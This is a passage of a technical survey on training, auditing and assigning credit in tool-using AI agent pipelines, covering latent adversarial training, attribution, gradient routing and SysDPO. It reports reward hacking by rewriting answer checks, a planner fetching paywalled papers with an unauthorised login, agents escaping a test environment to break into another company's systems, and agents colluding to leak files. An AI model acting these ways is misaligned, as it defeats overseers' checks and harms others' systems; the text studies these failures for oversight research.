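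A detector inside the planner doesn't need gradients to pass through the rest of the pipeline. One such detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads the planner's activations. As long as the text stays fixed, the probe's score varies smoothly with the planner's weights, so the developer can take a logged run and train the planner to change that score. The training signal reflects only what the planner represented when it wrote the query, not what the query led to.

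### Attacks on hidden states and inputs

Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's hidden states and then trains it to behave well anyway. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the objective:

min over θ, max over δ: L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

The first part of the network, f, turns the prompt x into a hidden state, and the rest, g, turns that state into word probabilities. L is high when the model gives a reply low probability. An inner loop looks for the disturbance δ that most increases the likelihood of a harmful reply ỹ relative to a harmless reply y. An outer loop then changes the weights θ to make the harmless reply more likely than the harmful one despite the disturbance. That paper's inner loop takes 16 gradient steps, limits the size of δ to 6, and disturbs the model at the embedding and three later layers.

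Hidden states are continuous, unlike words, so gradients can directly optimise a disturbance δ to them. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) adds that hidden states represent high-level concepts more abstractly than inputs do, so robustness learned there may last longer. It trains models to keep disagreeing with undesirable personality statements while δ pushes them to agree.

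Both replies exist before training starts, so the path from L back to δ contains no sampled word and the method works on the planner without changes. It doesn't work on the whole agent, because if L measured harm in the final report, its derivative with respect to δ would include da/dp and do/da. The developer could instead disturb the planner's states where a web page appears in its context, and train the planner to write a safe query despite the disturbance. This might protect it against hostile pages that nobody has written yet, although some disturbances would not match any possible page.

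Gradient-guided search looks for inputs that cause failures. An auditor differentiates a failure score with respect to the numbers that encode the input, uses the gradient to choose promising wording changes, and tests them by running the model. This works when the failure is in the planner's own output. When the failure appears only in the report, the auditor can't compute the gradient with respect to the user's question, because some steps between the question and the report have no usable derivatives.

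The auditor can still search the whole agent for failures with methods that use only outputs, such as evolutionary algorithms or reinforcement learning. The auditor can also look for failures in an open model and test whether they also occur in the agent. Casper and colleagues argue that gradient and output-only searches complement each other. Many output-only methods find natural-looking inputs, while gradient searches can find meaningless-looking strings that a person would be unlikely to try.

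### Tracing an output to its inputs

If the report makes a false claim, the reader may want to know which source it came from. Integrated gradients, which *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) uses to score parts of a model's reasoning, is one way to trace a single network's output F to its inputs. It moves in a straight line from an uninformative baseline x′ to the real input x and averages the gradient on the way:

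attribution to input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line

For example, let F = x₁ × x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 3). The average of ∂F/∂x₁ is 1.5, so the attribution to x₁ is 2 × 1.5 = 3. The average of ∂F/∂x₂ is 1, so the attribution to x₂ is 3 × 1 = 3. The two add up to 6, the full change in F.

In the planner, F could be the log-probability of a word in its notes, and the inputs could be the search results in its context. Gradients can flow from F back to the results because the results are fixed text by the time the planner reads them. They can't continue back to the query that fetched the results, and they can't start from the report because the writer returns no gradients.

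Some search components also allow gradient-based analysis. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) studies a retriever that encodes the query and each document as vectors and ranks documents by the dot product of the two. That score is smooth, so integrated gradients can show which words raised it. Gradients can't pass through the selection of the top few documents, because that step isn't smooth.

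Where gradients are unavailable, an overseer can compare texts. *LMLineage* (2026) matches each sentence an agent produced to the most similar passage in every document it received. The method needs only the log and works across tool calls. But similarity is weaker evidence of influence than a derivative, since several documents may give the same figure and the agent may have been able to produce it without them. *Towards End-to-End Model-Agnostic Explanations for RAG Systems* (2025) also avoids model internals, and explains the retriever and the text generator separately.

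Even a perfect attribution method needs a precise question, because the answers to different questions about the same action can lie in different parts of the run. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) gives the example of an action that involves a reservation. One auditor may ask which policy led the agent to choose the tool it used, and another may ask where the reservation number came from. The paper's method therefore takes the auditor's question as an input.

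### Tracing behaviour to training data

Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if its developer removed one training example and trained it again. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula:

influence(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training example, z′ is the output in question, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Roughly, an example scores highly if training on it would move the weights in a direction that makes the output more likely.

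Both gradients come from fixed text in a single model, so the developer can trace one of the planner's queries to its training data if they have both that data and the weights. They can't trace the report to that data, because the derivative of the report with respect to the planner's weights again contains da/dp.

The formula for influence functions assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which is rarely so for neural networks. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first to apply the method to models with at least 810 million weights, but it covered only pretraining and used models smaller than the assistant whose answers it examined. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the examples of a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence functions could find those examples.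 The high-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern.

The method looks even weaker for tool-using agents, which learn partly from their own runs. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT" in only some early runs, then tried to find those runs from their gradients. Several methods did more than four times better than chance, but so did ranking training steps by gradient size alone, which ignores the behaviour and did 4.2 to 4.5 times better.

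No method did noticeably better than chance within the early steps that had produced updates. Scores for individual runs were also unstable. One trained model gave 0.62 with one batch of sampled answers and 0.53 with another, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the gradients of the trigger word's own tokens pointed in the expected direction in all three training runs, so attribution to single words may be more useful than attribution to whole runs.

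### Choosing which weights learn

Gradient routing controls where in a network a behaviour is learned. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply the derivative on each connection by a number α that depends on the training example:

routed dL/dv = sum over later nodes u of α × routed dL/du × du/dv

Setting α to 1 everywhere gives ordinary backpropagation, and setting it to 0 stops a training example from changing whatever lies upstream. The network's outputs during training are unaffected. In one experiment, gradients from predictions of the word "California" could pass through only one number in the hidden state. That number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the experiment routed only "California".

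In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used this spreading to counter reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developer didn't intend. They added two small sets of weights to a model. Runs that a monitor flagged as cheating could update only one set, while other runs updated both. After training, they deleted the set that had learned from the flagged runs.

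The first test of routing used number puzzles where the model also returned the code that checked its answer, so it could cheat by rewriting the check. The monitor detected only one form of cheating. When the experimenters penalised flagged runs, an eight-billion-parameter model stopped using that form but used another in about 26% of runs. With routing, cheating of every kind fell nearly to zero after the deletion. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

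Routing needs gradients only through the policy, so it still works when a run includes a search engine or code interpreter. The score-function estimator gives each run its own term in the loss, and the developer applies the mask when backpropagating that term through the policy. Ward and colleagues used only single-turn tasks for reinforcement learning, though, so their evidence that routing works with tool use comes from one experiment with recorded runs.

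In one test of routing, a 32-billion-weight model was trained to imitate multi-turn coding runs. Half of the runs involved cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. The model never cheated on 99 new tasks, even when told to, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% of them. Without that instruction, models trained with most methods rarely cheated, so those results revealed little about how the methods compare. Each method also had only one training run. Routing can also fail if useful skills end up in the deleted weights, or if the policy cheats in every run and never practises the intended behaviour.

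### The requirements compared

In this table, "past tools" means that a score for the final result can train a model earlier in the pipeline.

| Technique | Access needed | Reach in a pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Differentiable word probabilities of the trained model; final text | Past tools, to any model with adjustable weights |
| DPO | The same probabilities, a reference copy and logged pairs of runs | Past tools, to any model with adjustable weights |
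| Step-level reward model | The same probabilities; text of each step | Every logged step |
| Debate or critique training | The same probabilities; a judge's verdicts | Past tools in principle; the main experiments used none |
| Differentiable reward | Gradients of the reward model and the text's author | Stops at the first sampled word unless approximated |
| Differentiable detector | Activations and gradients | One model |
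| Latent adversarial training | Activations, gradients and adjustable weights | One model, with fixed replies |
| Gradient-guided input search | Gradients with respect to the input | One model |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients with respect to the input | From one model's output probabilities to the text in its context |
| Influence functions | Weights, gradients and training data | From one model's words to its own training data |
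| Gradient routing | Gradients, adjustable weights and labels for some runs | One model at a time, with rewards from the whole pipeline |

### Are outputs enough for an audit?

An auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs has access to only two items in the table, the judge's verdicts and the logged text. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that this access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Tests can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can rule one out without further assumptions. A developer who knows the tests can also fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

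A model may flatter users by echoing their politics. An auditor who sees only its outputs can collect conversations in which it doesn't do this. An auditor who can also see its activations can check whether any classifier can recover the user's politics from them. If none can, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adapt its answers, although a failed search doesn't prove that the information is absent. To protect trade secrets, auditors could work on the developer's premises or run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights.

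In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that output-only access should be the minimum for every audit. The same training data and methods can produce many different models, whereas outputs are direct evidence about the one people will use. The same test also works after the developer replaces the model's architecture. Cen and Alur accept that auditors cannot learn a developer's intentions from outputs and that some audits need more access, so the disagreement is mainly about what to require by default.

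A test of a pipeline's final reports covers the planner, search engine and writer together, and still works if the developer changes any of them, but it can't show which one failed. Cen and Alur discuss access to a system's "skeleton", meaning its architecture and how its components interact, without the weights. They consider this insufficient on its own, but for a pipeline it would show an auditor which components to examine.

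Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained simulated auditors with different amounts of access, data and computing power. When these auditors estimated how differently a small classifier treated two groups, internal access helped little, because the outputs already contained the answer. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for reasonably large auditing models, and deeper access reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03.

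Access mattered much more when the developer might cheat by reporting the classifier's answer to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final answers did no better than chance at detecting this, however many queries they made. For lies told by four large language models, detectors scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer, and 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers (0.5 is chance). With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, they scored 0.98, and further layers added almost nothing. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, the score with full access fell from 0.99 to an average of 0.67. None of the three tasks involved a pipeline, so the results don't show how much a log of tool calls would help.

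Investigators of real incidents may find those logs easier to get than activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines grey-box access as having a deployed system's prompts, tool-call records and settings, but not the model's weights. A company that builds on someone else's model normally has this level of access.

Outsiders usually get less access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that it depends on the developer's discretion. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers did the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

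## Assigning credit to tool calls

A reward can train a planner even when gradients cannot pass through the search engine it uses, but the reward is a single number for a run that may contain dozens of searches, scripts and notes. Credit assignment means deciding how much each of those steps contributed to the outcome. More accurate credit lets developers train an agent with fewer runs. It also matters to overseers, because crediting the wrong step can teach an agent to repeat a call it should never have made.

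### One score for every word

The usual starting point is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several runs of the same task:

advantage of a run = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every word the model wrote in a run receives that run's advantage, which is the run's reward minus the mean reward across attempts at the same question, divided by the standard deviation. If the literature-review agent attempts one question four times and earns rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Some versions, including the one in Zhang's survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, don't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are ±0.5.

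Suppose that in the first run the planner fetched a paywalled paper with a login it had no permission to use, and the report came out well. Training reinforces that fetch as strongly as the legitimate searches in the same run. In the third run the planner found the right trials, but the writer misread the planner's notes, so training makes those good searches less likely.

Such mistakes partly cancel over many runs. A forbidden call that doesn't affect the result appears in both good and bad runs, so the credit and blame it receives average out to roughly zero. But a single score for the whole run is a noisier guide when runs are long. Zhang describes a failure called the "echo trap", in which agents trained this way settle into repeating one tool call with the same parameters. This evidence comes from a single study, and Zhang doesn't claim that it applies to long runs in general.

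### The value before and after a call

A critic is a model that predicts the final reward from the run so far. Suppose an agent searches once and then answers. The critic predicts a 0.5 chance of success before the search and 0.8 after it, but the answer is wrong. The search gets a credit of 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3, and the answer gets 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. GRPO would have given both steps the same negative credit.

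The two credits add up to −0.5, which is the actual reward minus the critic's first prediction. The critic therefore divides the run's total credit among the steps without changing it. Whether the division is correct depends on how we define "correct" and on whether 0.5 and 0.8 were good predictions.

### Credit as a comparison

Zhang defines credit as a causal contrast. Take one action in a run and put the agent and its environment back in the state they were in just before it. Replace the action, let the run continue under the same rules, and compare the rewards:

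credit = average of (reward with the actual action − reward with the replacement), from the same restored state

A tool call's credit depends on what would replace it. In the earlier example of a planner that searches with probability 0.6, a report succeeded with probability 0.7 after a search and 0.4 without one. The search is worth 0.3 compared with not searching, and 0.12 compared with the planner's usual mixture of the two, which succeeds with probability 0.58. Both figures are correct, so a developer who reports the credit of a search without naming the alternative has defined it incompletely. Credit also depends on what happens after the call. A query that returns a dense statistical table may be valuable to a strong model and worthless to one that can't read the table.

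According to Zhang's first proposition, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the credit if the developer restores the same effective state, both actions are possible there, and both branches have the same later policy, time limit, scoring and sources of randomness. Using the same random numbers in both branches may change the noise, but not the quantity that the average estimates.

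Restoring the effective state takes more than copying the transcript. Zhang distinguishes feeding the text back into the model, resuming the model's exact internal state, and restoring the external environment. Feeding the text back can add noise, so Zhang recommends running some branches that should be identical and measuring how much they differ. Even a search that changes nothing can return different results if the engine has updated its index since the original run.

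Restarts also take a lot of time and compute. VinePPO, a method for training models on mathematics, estimates the value of a half-written solution by sampling several ways to finish it. This is practical when only text has to be restored. For a 64-turn agent run, sampling eight continuations from every turn would require 512 more partial runs, and resetting a sandbox can take seconds to minutes. GiGPO, an alternative in Zhang's survey, finds states that recur across different runs and compares what the agent did next. It needs no extra runs, but it assumes that states that look the same are identical.

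### What a log can't settle

Zhang's second proposition is that if something missing from the log influences both the action and the outcome, the log alone may not be enough to determine even whether the action's credit is positive or negative.

Suppose a hidden setting is on in half of the runs. The agent calls a tool when the setting is on and doesn't when it is off. The text before the choice is always the same, and every run succeeds. Two quite different worlds would produce this log:

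| Hidden setting | What the agent did | World A: result with a call / without | World B: result with a call / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Called the tool | Success / failure | Success / success |
| Off | Didn't call it | Success / success | Failure / success |

In world A, calling the tool helps when the setting is on and makes no difference when it is off, so its average credit is +0.5. In world B, calling it makes no difference when the setting is on and ruins the run when it is off, so its average credit is −0.5. More logs wouldn't show which world the agent is in, because the worlds differ only in the results of choices the agent never made. An experimenter who could restore the state and force the other choice would soon find out.

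The score-function estimator still needs no restored states, because the planner's words are random draws that depend only on its context. If the developer has logged that whole context, no hidden setting can affect the words, and comparisons over enough runs are fair. Zhang gives the general conditions for learning from logs. Given the recorded state, the choice must be unrelated to what would have happened under each option, and each option must have some chance of occurring.

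A developer who logs everything can come close to meeting these conditions for the planner. An auditor who has only a transcript of another company's agent can't assume they hold, because that company may route requests between models, add hidden instructions or keep a memory outside the transcript. Even the developer almost never sees the same long context twice, so they need a critic, a judge or some other model to generalise from similar cases, and that model's errors become errors in the credit.

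Most of the methods below take this second route. Their results warrant some caution because, in a fixed set of 42 papers that Zhang audited, only 19 fully matched the model, data and computing budget across the methods they compared, 10 repeated the training to measure uncertainty, and 21 reported no uncertainty.

### A critic for each stage of a tool call

*Knowing When to Ask* (Kumar, Wu and Suley, 2026) applies the before-and-after calculation to agents that search and run Python. Its method, CARL, splits each run wherever tool use changes the context. The agent writes the query in one segment, extracts the useful facts from the result in the next, and gives the final answer in the last. The critic is a small network attached to the model during training, and it learns to predict success only from whether final answers are right or wrong.

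In one failed run, the agent needed to know when a film's director was born. The search returned a passage with the director's name and birth year, but the agent extracted only the name. The query received +0.28 and the extraction −0.22, so training could encourage the query and discourage the extraction.

With a seven-billion-weight model, CARL answered an average of 42.2% of questions correctly on three search benchmarks. PPO with a critic at every token reached 35.5%, and GRPO reached 31.5%. CARL also changed how the agent handled search results, so these figures don't isolate the effect of credit. A set of controlled tests on a three-billion-weight model does so better:

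| How the method assigned credit | Average score on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Separately to query, extraction and answer | 48.0 |
| Jointly to each query and its extraction | 46.0 |
| To the same number of segments, cut at line breaks | 43.6 |
| To the same number of segments, cut at random | 42.2 |
| To CARL's segments, each compared with the final outcome | 40.9 |
| To each token, looking many tokens ahead | 40.4 |

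The rule in the fifth row compares each step with the final outcome instead of the next prediction. In the example with predictions of 0.5 and 0.8, the search gets 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and the answer gets 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. When rewards are 0 or 1, this rule can never give positive credit to a step in a failed run or negative credit to a step in a successful one, so it brings back much of GRPO's problem even with a critic.

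CARL needs no restored states, but it depends heavily on the critic. Without a separate phase to train the critic first, the average score fell from 48.0 to 39.8. For the larger model, that phase took about 420 GPU-hours, roughly as much as the reinforcement learning itself. The trained critic still made mistakes. Its prediction rose after 79% of successful extractions and fell after 72% of extractions that lost an answer the search had found.

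A critic's score also reflects luck. In another failed run, the agent wrote a reasonable query, but the search engine returned a passage about a different person with a similar name. Kumar and colleagues describe the query's credit of −0.31 as correct. It is correct as a training signal, because luck averages out over many runs. But an overseer who used that number to judge the query would blame the agent for the search engine's mistake.

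Better credit assignment did reduce needless tool calls, which helps an overseer because any call could do harm. On questions that the larger model could answer from memory, CARL used a tool 39% of the time, compared with 83% for PPO, and was right more often (87% compared with 77%).

### Separate scores for calls and answers

*SLCA-GRPO* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits each run in two. In one example, a user asks where an order is, and the agent fetches the order's full history instead of making a simple status call, but still answers correctly. In another case, the agent looks up the correct order and refund policy, then says that an opened item qualifies for a refund to the customer's card when the policy allows only store credit. A single score for each run could reinforce the wrong call in the first case and discourage the correct ones in the second.

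The method calculates two GRPO advantages within the same group of 16 runs. One comes from a score for the tool calls and applies only to the words before the final answer. The other comes from a score for the answer and applies only to the answer. Calculating them separately requires no critic or extra runs.

With a seven-billion-weight model, success on held-out tasks similar to the training data rose from 76.6% under GRPO to 79.1%. Success on these tasks means reaching a threshold on the same tool-call score that training maximised, so the gain provides little evidence about whether the score was a good one. Results on τ²-Bench, where the agent serves simulated airline, retail and telecoms customers, are more informative. Success there rose from 31.9% to 41.0%, although a three-billion-weight model gained only 1.1 percentage points.

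The main experiments needed a reference list of correct calls for every task. The method also assumes that a scorer can judge a call without knowing how the answer turned out. This assumption is reasonable for looking up an order, but less so for research, where the value of a search often becomes clear only later. In the literature-review agent, the rule would prevent the reader's mark from training anything, because it would apply only to the writer's words and the developer can't change the writer.

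All the tool calls in a run share one score, as Zhan and colleagues acknowledge. If the planner made nine good searches and one forbidden fetch, a penalty on that score would discourage all ten calls.

### When tool calls lose on balance

Run-level credit can also work against tool use as a whole. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a three-billion-parameter model that learned to solve mathematics problems with code. Its accuracy first rose, then fell below that of a model trained without tools. The tool-using model kept calling tools about as often, but a smaller share of its calls ran successfully.

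The paper attributes the decline to the total credit that tool calls receive. The version of GRPO it studies balances positive and negative advantages across all the turns in a group, but not across the tool calls. In a group of four two-turn runs where three succeed and one fails, the advantage is about +0.58 for each successful run and −1.73 for the failed one. If each successful run contains 40 tokens of tool calls and the failed run contains 80, their total credit is 3 × 40 × 0.58 − 80 × 1.73, or about −69, even though three-quarters of the runs succeeded.

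Failed runs tend to contain more tool calls because the model tries again after an error. If the run still fails, every retry receives the same negative advantage, including those that ran correctly. The training software then gives long failed runs even more weight by averaging over tokens. This weighting turned a positive total into a negative one in 74% of training batches.

The proposed method, transition-aware credit assignment (TACA), makes three changes:

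- When the average advantage of the tool calls for a question is negative, it raises all of them equally until the average is zero.
- It compares the average reward of runs that used tools with that of runs that answered directly, and adjusts the credit for opening a tool call to match.
- It stores tool calls from runs with correct answers and trains the model to reproduce them.

TACA raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 28.6% to 33.2% for a model with 1.5 billion weights, and from 39.9% to 43.5% for one with 3 billion. Removing any one of the changes lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about three points. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the success rate rose from 56.8% to 67.2%, slightly above GiGPO's 65.0%.

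TACA never restores a state in the middle of a run. Its comparison between tool use and direct answers is still fairly sound because all the runs start from the same question, but it can only measure the value of tool use in general, not the value of a particular call.

The other two changes could undermine an overseer. If penalties for forbidden calls pushed the average below zero, the first change would add the difference back to every call, including the forbidden ones. A developer could avoid this by applying the penalties after this adjustment. The store of past calls is riskier because it accepts any call from a run with a correct answer, so it would train the planner directly on the unauthorised fetch from the first of the four runs.

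### Who could have known better

The step where an error appears may not be the step that caused it. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Of Errors and Echoes*, illustrate this with a user who wants item A and allows payment only by gift card:

| Step | What the agent does | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects item B | New error |
| 2 | Checks the stock of item B before the mismatch is visible | Inherited error, no separate blame |
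| 3 | Keeps using item B after the mismatch is visible | Missed correction |
| 4 | Switches to item A | Successful correction |
| 5 | Pays by credit card | New error |

ECHO uses a language model as the judge. The judge first reads the whole run to find possible errors and trace their effects. It then assesses up to eight actions separately, using only the information available to the agent at the time of each action. This keeps it from blaming step 2, for example, for a mismatch that only became visible at step 3.

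ECHO next divides the blame. The two requirements are equally important, so each has a weight of 0.5. The wrong-item error was reversible, which halves its weight to 0.25, and steps 1 and 3 each receive 0.125. The card payment was irreversible, so step 5 receives the full 0.5. Each distinct error also adds a direct penalty. Step 4 earns some credit for the repair, but only up to a fixed fraction of the penalty for step 1, so that an agent can't gain overall by making mistakes and fixing them.

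Diao and colleagues accept that they can't tell from a single run how much each decision contributed, so the equal split is a convention rather than a measurement. The method needs no restored states, but it depends on the judge, so they check samples of its judgements against human-style independent annotations and discard kinds of evidence that prove too unreliable.

ECHO scored highest on five of six tool-use benchmarks with both a 4-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter model. On multi-turn function calling, the larger model scored 49.2 and the next best system 43.7. Several of the rival systems came with their own training environments, so the gap may not be due only to how ECHO assigns credit.

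Of these methods, ECHO comes closest to what an overseer wants. It treats the payment rule as a separate requirement, so step 5 loses credit even if the final reward depends only on whether the right item arrived. However, ECHO takes its list of requirements from the user's instructions and the tools' documentation, so an overseer would have to make sure their own rules appeared there.

### Credit from the model's own probabilities

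Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, look for step scores that need neither a judge nor reruns, which irreversible actions rule out. Their "progress advantage" compares the trained model with the reference copy from before reinforcement learning:

advantage of an action = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference)

Here β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the trained model close to the reference. If β is 0.1, and the trained model gives a query a probability of 0.3 while the reference gives it 0.1, the query's advantage is about 0.11. The formula is exact when training has found the best possible balance between reward and penalty, even if the tools respond at random. Real training stops short of that balance, so the scores are approximate. They are also poor if the two models are too similar or too different.

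The developer can calculate this score for the planner but not for the writer, because the writer's owner provides neither set of probabilities. Oh and colleagues use the score on finished runs to choose the best of several attempts, predict failure, and find the step that caused a failed run (failure attribution).

The score has the same blind spots as the reward used in training. If training reinforced the unauthorised fetch, the trained model makes that fetch more often than the reference does, so the formula counts it as progress.

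### Dividing credit among several models

When several models work together, a developer may want to know which of them deserves the credit. The simplest test replaces one model with a basic substitute and measures the change. Suppose the literature-review agent succeeds at these rates:

| Planner | Writer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Basic | 0.2 |
| Basic | Strong | 0.4 |
| Strong | Basic | 0.5 |
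| Strong | Strong | 0.9 |

Replacing the strong planner lowers success by 0.5, and replacing the strong writer lowers it by 0.4. These credits add up to 0.9, but the two models together raised success by only 0.7. The totals differ because the test counts the benefit of their working together twice.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids this by averaging each model's contribution over every order in which the models could join. The strong planner adds 0.3 if it joins first and 0.5 if it joins second, for an average of 0.4. The strong writer adds 0.2 if it joins first and 0.4 if it joins second, for an average of 0.3, so the credits now add up to 0.7. An exact calculation requires evaluating every combination of models, which means 1,024 combinations for a pipeline of ten, so practical methods evaluate only a sample.

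Both calculations suit pipelines because they need only outputs. The developer can swap the writer without seeing its weights and, as long as the runs have no lasting effects, can rerun the pipeline from the original question alone. Some methods skip the reruns. Zhang notes that C3, which removes one turn or agent at a time, generally has a language model estimate how the run would have gone. The accuracy of the credit then depends on that estimate.

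SHARP combines a reward for the whole task with a sampled Shapley term and a tool-use score for each agent. In a survey, Zhang lists average improvements of 23.7% over single-agent baselines and 14.1% over multi-agent ones, but warns against ranking SHARP against methods tested on other tasks. Dr. MAS keeps GRPO but scales each agent's advantages by that agent's own rewards, because a shared average can destabilise training when the agents do different jobs.

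This kind of credit can be the basis for a local reward, which scores one component's output, but it doesn't identify a bad call inside that component. A planner that made nine excellent searches and one forbidden fetch would still receive a high Shapley value.

### A useful violation still earns credit

Suppose the unauthorised fetch raises the chance of a good report from 0.5 to 0.8. A perfectly accurate critic gives the fetch a credit of +0.3. GRPO also favours the fetch on average, but with much more noise. More accurate credit for task success would therefore more reliably train the planner to make the forbidden fetch. Only a separate judgement that the fetch was forbidden, from a rule, a monitor or a person, can make training discourage it.

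Once an overseer has that judgement, the choice of credit method determines how precisely a penalty can land:

| Method | State to restore | Main assumption | Narrowest target for a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The original question | Errors average out over many runs | A whole run |
| Restored-state comparison | Agent and environment just before the action | Both branches continue under the same rules | One action |
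| Segment critic | None | The critic predicts success accurately | One query, extraction or answer |
| Separate scores for calls and answers | The original question | A scorer can judge calls without the answer | All the calls in a run |
| Responsibility judge | The original question | The judge knows what the agent could have known | One action |
| Probability ratio | None | Training came close to its optimum | One action |
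| Swapping models | The original question | The substitute is a fair comparison | One model |

If the developer subtracts 1 from the reward of the first of the four GRPO runs, the rewards become 0, 1, 0 and 0, and every word in that run gets an advantage of −0.58, including the honest searches. If the developer instead applies the penalty to the fetch, its credit becomes 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 and the searches keep the credit they earned. An accurate critic also shows how large the penalty has to be, because any penalty smaller than 0.3 would leave the violation with positive credit.

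## Training the parts from a judgement on the whole

Readers mark the finished report, not the planner's queries or its notes to the writer. The developer of the literature-review agent could align each component separately, by training the planner to write good queries and choosing a writer with good prose, and hope this produces a good agent. They could also use the marks on finished reports to adjust several components together. Training on judgements of the whole has usually done better in published comparisons, but nearly all of these measure task performance, not safety.

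### Good components in a bad system

Wang and colleagues, who developed SysDPO, asked GPT-4 to have the image generator DALL-E draw three pictures of a cat growing progressively angrier. In one attempt, GPT-4 wrote captions describing a calm cat, a slightly irritated cat and a very angry cat, and DALL-E drew each caption accurately. But the pictures didn't show a clear progression, although those from a second attempt did. Neither model made an obvious mistake, so testing each one separately would not have revealed the problem.

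Safety can fail in the same way. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden goal together even if neither can reach it alone. For example, if one agent can read private files but can't contact anyone, and another can send emails but can't read files, they can leak a file only by working together. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that safety is not compositional, meaning that a system can be unsafe even when every agent in it is safe.

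These proofs show that such failures are possible, not that they are common. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) gives some evidence about real models. GPT-5 fully carried out 22.5% of a set of hazardous tasks when working alone, but 61.2% when working as the subordinate of a more permissive model.

### Ranking whole runs

SysDPO extends direct preference optimisation to pipelines. It represents a pipeline as a directed graph without loops, in which each node is a piece of text or an image and arrows run to it from whatever its author read. Suppose one model reads a question x and writes a draft y, then a second model reads both and writes the answer z. The probability of the run is:

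p(y, z | x) = p₁(y | x) × p₂(z | x, y)

SysDPO applies the ordinary DPO loss to the probabilities of whole runs instead of single outputs. A run's probability is the product of the probabilities of each model's output, so its logarithm, which the loss uses, is a sum with one term for each model. If training makes the preferred draft twice as likely and the preferred answer three times as likely, the preferred run becomes six times as likely, and its log-probability rises by log 6, which is log 2 + log 3. The developer can differentiate each term with respect to its own model's weights, so no gradient has to pass from the answer back through the words of the draft. The models still affect each other's training, because the size of every update depends on how well the whole system already separates the preferred run from the rejected one.

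This version, SysDPO-Direct, needs the intermediate text of every ranked run. Most preference datasets contain only questions and ranked answers, so Wang and colleagues also propose SysDPO-Sampling. The first model writes a few different drafts, and the software adds up the probability of reaching the ranked answer through each. In their tests, two drafts worked as well as four.

### What the alignment theorem guarantees

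Wang and colleagues define a system as perfectly aligned if its outputs match people's preferences in this sense:

odds that people prefer A to B = (probability of A / probability of B)^β

Suppose people prefer report A to report B three times out of four, which is odds of 3 to 1. A perfectly aligned system produces A three times as often as B with β = 1, and nine times as often with β = 0.5.

Their theorem states that SysDPO-Direct produces a perfectly aligned system under three main conditions. Training must reach the minimum of the loss on unlimited preference data. Every possible combination of intermediate and final outputs must have some chance of appearing in those data. The reference model must give every output the same probability. The theorem also assumes that each final output has a hidden score, and that the difference between two outputs' scores determines how often people prefer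 one output to the other.

Real training meets none of the three conditions. A dataset covers a tiny fraction of the notes a planner could write. The reference is normally a trained language model, and Wang and colleagues say this choice is important when data are limited.

Because the preferences depend only on the final output, the proof also implies that two runs ending in the same report must be equally likely at the optimum, whatever notes came before it. An ideal planner would therefore write every possible set of notes equally often, including gibberish, and an ideal writer would ignore them. With an ordinary reference model, an ideal planner instead favours notes that the original planner might have written and that tend to lead to good reports. The theorem doesn't guarantee in either case that the notes are accurate or that the planner obtained them legitimately. It also doesn't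 cover the literature-review agent, because a fixed writer can't learn to produce a good report from whatever notes it receives.

### Joint training and best-of-several selection

The first experiment paired a language model, Llama 3 8B, with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Users asked for three images in which some quality, such as brightness or coldness, increased steadily. A separate network measured that quality in each image, and a formula combined the three measurements into a score that was higher for larger, more even increases. The developers ranked image sequences by this score to create 6,000 preference pairs.

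| Method | Sequences in the correct order | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32% | −0.20 |
| Train only the image generator | 38% | −0.03 |
| Train only the language model | 65% | 0.23 |
| Pick the best of four sequences | 67% | 0.16 |
| Train both with SysDPO | 73% | 0.25 |

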